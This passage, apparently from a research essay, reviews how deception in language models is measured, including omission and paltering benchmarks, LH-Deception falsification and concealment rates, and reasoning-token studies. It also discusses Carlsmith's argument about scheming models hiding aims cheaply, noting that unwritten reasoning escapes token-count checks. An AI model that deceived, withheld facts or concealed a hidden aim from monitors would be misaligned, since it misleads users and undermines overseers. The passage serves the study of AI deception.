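For GPT-4o mini, the paper reports a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but the index formula gives 0.52 for that correlation. All six pairs of figures in that comparison have the same tenfold discrepancy. The correlations are probably misprinted, since the paper also reports that they were not statistically significant.

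### How often models leave things out

A test that counts only false statements would miss omissions and true but misleading statements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, reviewed 50 tests of deceptive or misleading output. All 50 covered fabrication, but only 18 percent covered omission. Three touched on misleading truths, and none made them its main subject. Shi and colleagues explain that testing for omission requires deciding what the model should have mentioned, and testing for misleading truths requires judging what a reader would infer.

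Some newer work does count misleading true statements. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) has a judge answer two separate questions about a model that has done something wrong. The first is whether the model made a false statement; omission alone does not count. The second is whether it drew attention to innocent explanations, which could all be true.

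Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, go through the facts a model was given, one at a time. Each fact gets a weight from 1 to 3 for importance and four scores from 0 to 1, for omission, falsehood, changing the subject and vagueness. The used-car seller in the negotiation experiments shows how this works. Suppose the breakdowns have a weight of 3 and the cold start a weight of 1. An answer that mentions only the cold start might score 1 for omitting the breakdowns and 1 for changing the subject, an average of 0.5 over the four scores. The cold start itself is reported accurately and scores 0. The total is:

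(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 1) ≈ 0.38

Counting only falsehoods would give this answer 0.

On 600 answers that two experts had labeled, this method scored a deceptive answer higher than an honest one about 94 percent of the time. Asking the same model whether an answer was deceptive reached 90 percent. On 47 longer conversations, the method reached 65 percent. It also requires the full list of facts, which a customer talking to a chatbot doesn't have. These results measure how well the method detects deception, not how often models omit facts or palter.

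The best figures on how often language models deceive come from *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 11 models worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated manager, under pressure from events such as an investor growing impatient. Another model then read the whole exchange and labeled deceptive replies as falsification, concealment (leaving out relevant information) or equivocation (being vague or evasive). It flagged between 21 and 79 percent of replies, depending on the model tested.

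Most of the deception in every model was falsification. The researchers gave exact shares for two models, and these shares varied with the kind of pressure.

| Share of deception | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 60–72% | 75–88% |
| Concealment | 11–22% | 2–10% |
| Equivocation | 14–20% | 4–16% |

Human liars report almost the opposite, since they prefer to stay close to the truth. If a language model can make things up with little effort, it has less reason to avoid doing so. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the judge can see a false figure in a reply but can find an omission only by noticing what is missing. The instructions also counted outside information as falsification if it was presented as company data, even when it was accurate. Human reviewers agreed well with the judge about whether replies were deceptive, but they did not check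 its labels for the type of deception. None of the three labels is specifically for precise, true statements that mislead.

### Whether hiding something takes extra computation

The human evidence on effort bears on an older argument about AI. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether training could produce a model that secretly pursues its own aims while appearing cooperative. One reason for doubt is that training may favor models that reach good answers with less computation. Any model has to work out how to do its task, but a model with a hidden aim also has to reason about how cooperating serves that aim and what to conceal. If both kinds of model perform equally well, such training should favor the one without a hidden aim.

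The extra reasoning that concealment requires may be small. If a task takes 1,000 units of computation and concealment takes another 5, an honest model saves only about half a percent. Almost any difference in how well the honest and deceptive models do the task could outweigh that.

Human deception suggests why misleading with true statements could take a model little effort. Like a person who leaves something out, a model that does its task properly and never mentions its hidden aim would have no false story to invent or keep consistent, because its account of the task would be true. It would still have to decide when to hide something and what to hide, including anything that might hint at the aim. The people who followed the man with the bandana faced the same problem with the package he was carrying. To palter, the model would also need a true statement that misleads, and finding one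 may take some effort.

Deception may burden people and language models in different ways. A person has to remember what he told the police last week, whereas a language model can usually refer to the earlier conversation as it writes. Omission appeals to human liars because it leaves them less to remember, but this advantage may be smaller for a model. No one has shown that models have anything like moral discomfort either.

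Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, measured the computation involved in plain lies by counting reasoning tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes while working out an answer. They told three models to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone who doesn't care about the truth, then had them answer 210 multiple-choice questions. All three used more reasoning tokens for false answers than for true ones. Google's Gemma used about 11 percent more, OpenAI's GPT-OSS twice as many and Alibaba's Qwen about three times as many.

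Those increases are sizable, but the experiment has the same weakness as the Sheffield lie test, because models told to answer wrongly had to find the right answer first. Some of the extra reasoning also went into interpreting the role or choosing among three wrong options. The models told not to care about the truth used about as many tokens as the liars, or more, which suggests that much of the increase came from the unusual instructions. Spontaneous deception might require less extra reasoning.

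Morales and colleagues cite an analysis by Taylor and Bergen in which four models reasoned for longer when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to. They also cite a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that written reasoning tended to be longer when it left out something that had influenced the answer. The second finding comes closest to measuring omission, but it doesn't show that the omission caused the extra length. Harder questions might lead to both longer reasoning and omissions.

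No study seems to have measured how much extra computation a language model needs to omit a fact or to palter. The test suggested for human car sellers would also work on a model if it counted reasoning tokens instead of response times and added an instruction to leave out the breakdowns. But the token count would miss any reasoning that the model doesn't write out. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so unwritten reasoning would take up some of the network's capacity instead of adding tokens. Whether training would favor a model that saved that capacity is a separate question from whether it favors a faster one.
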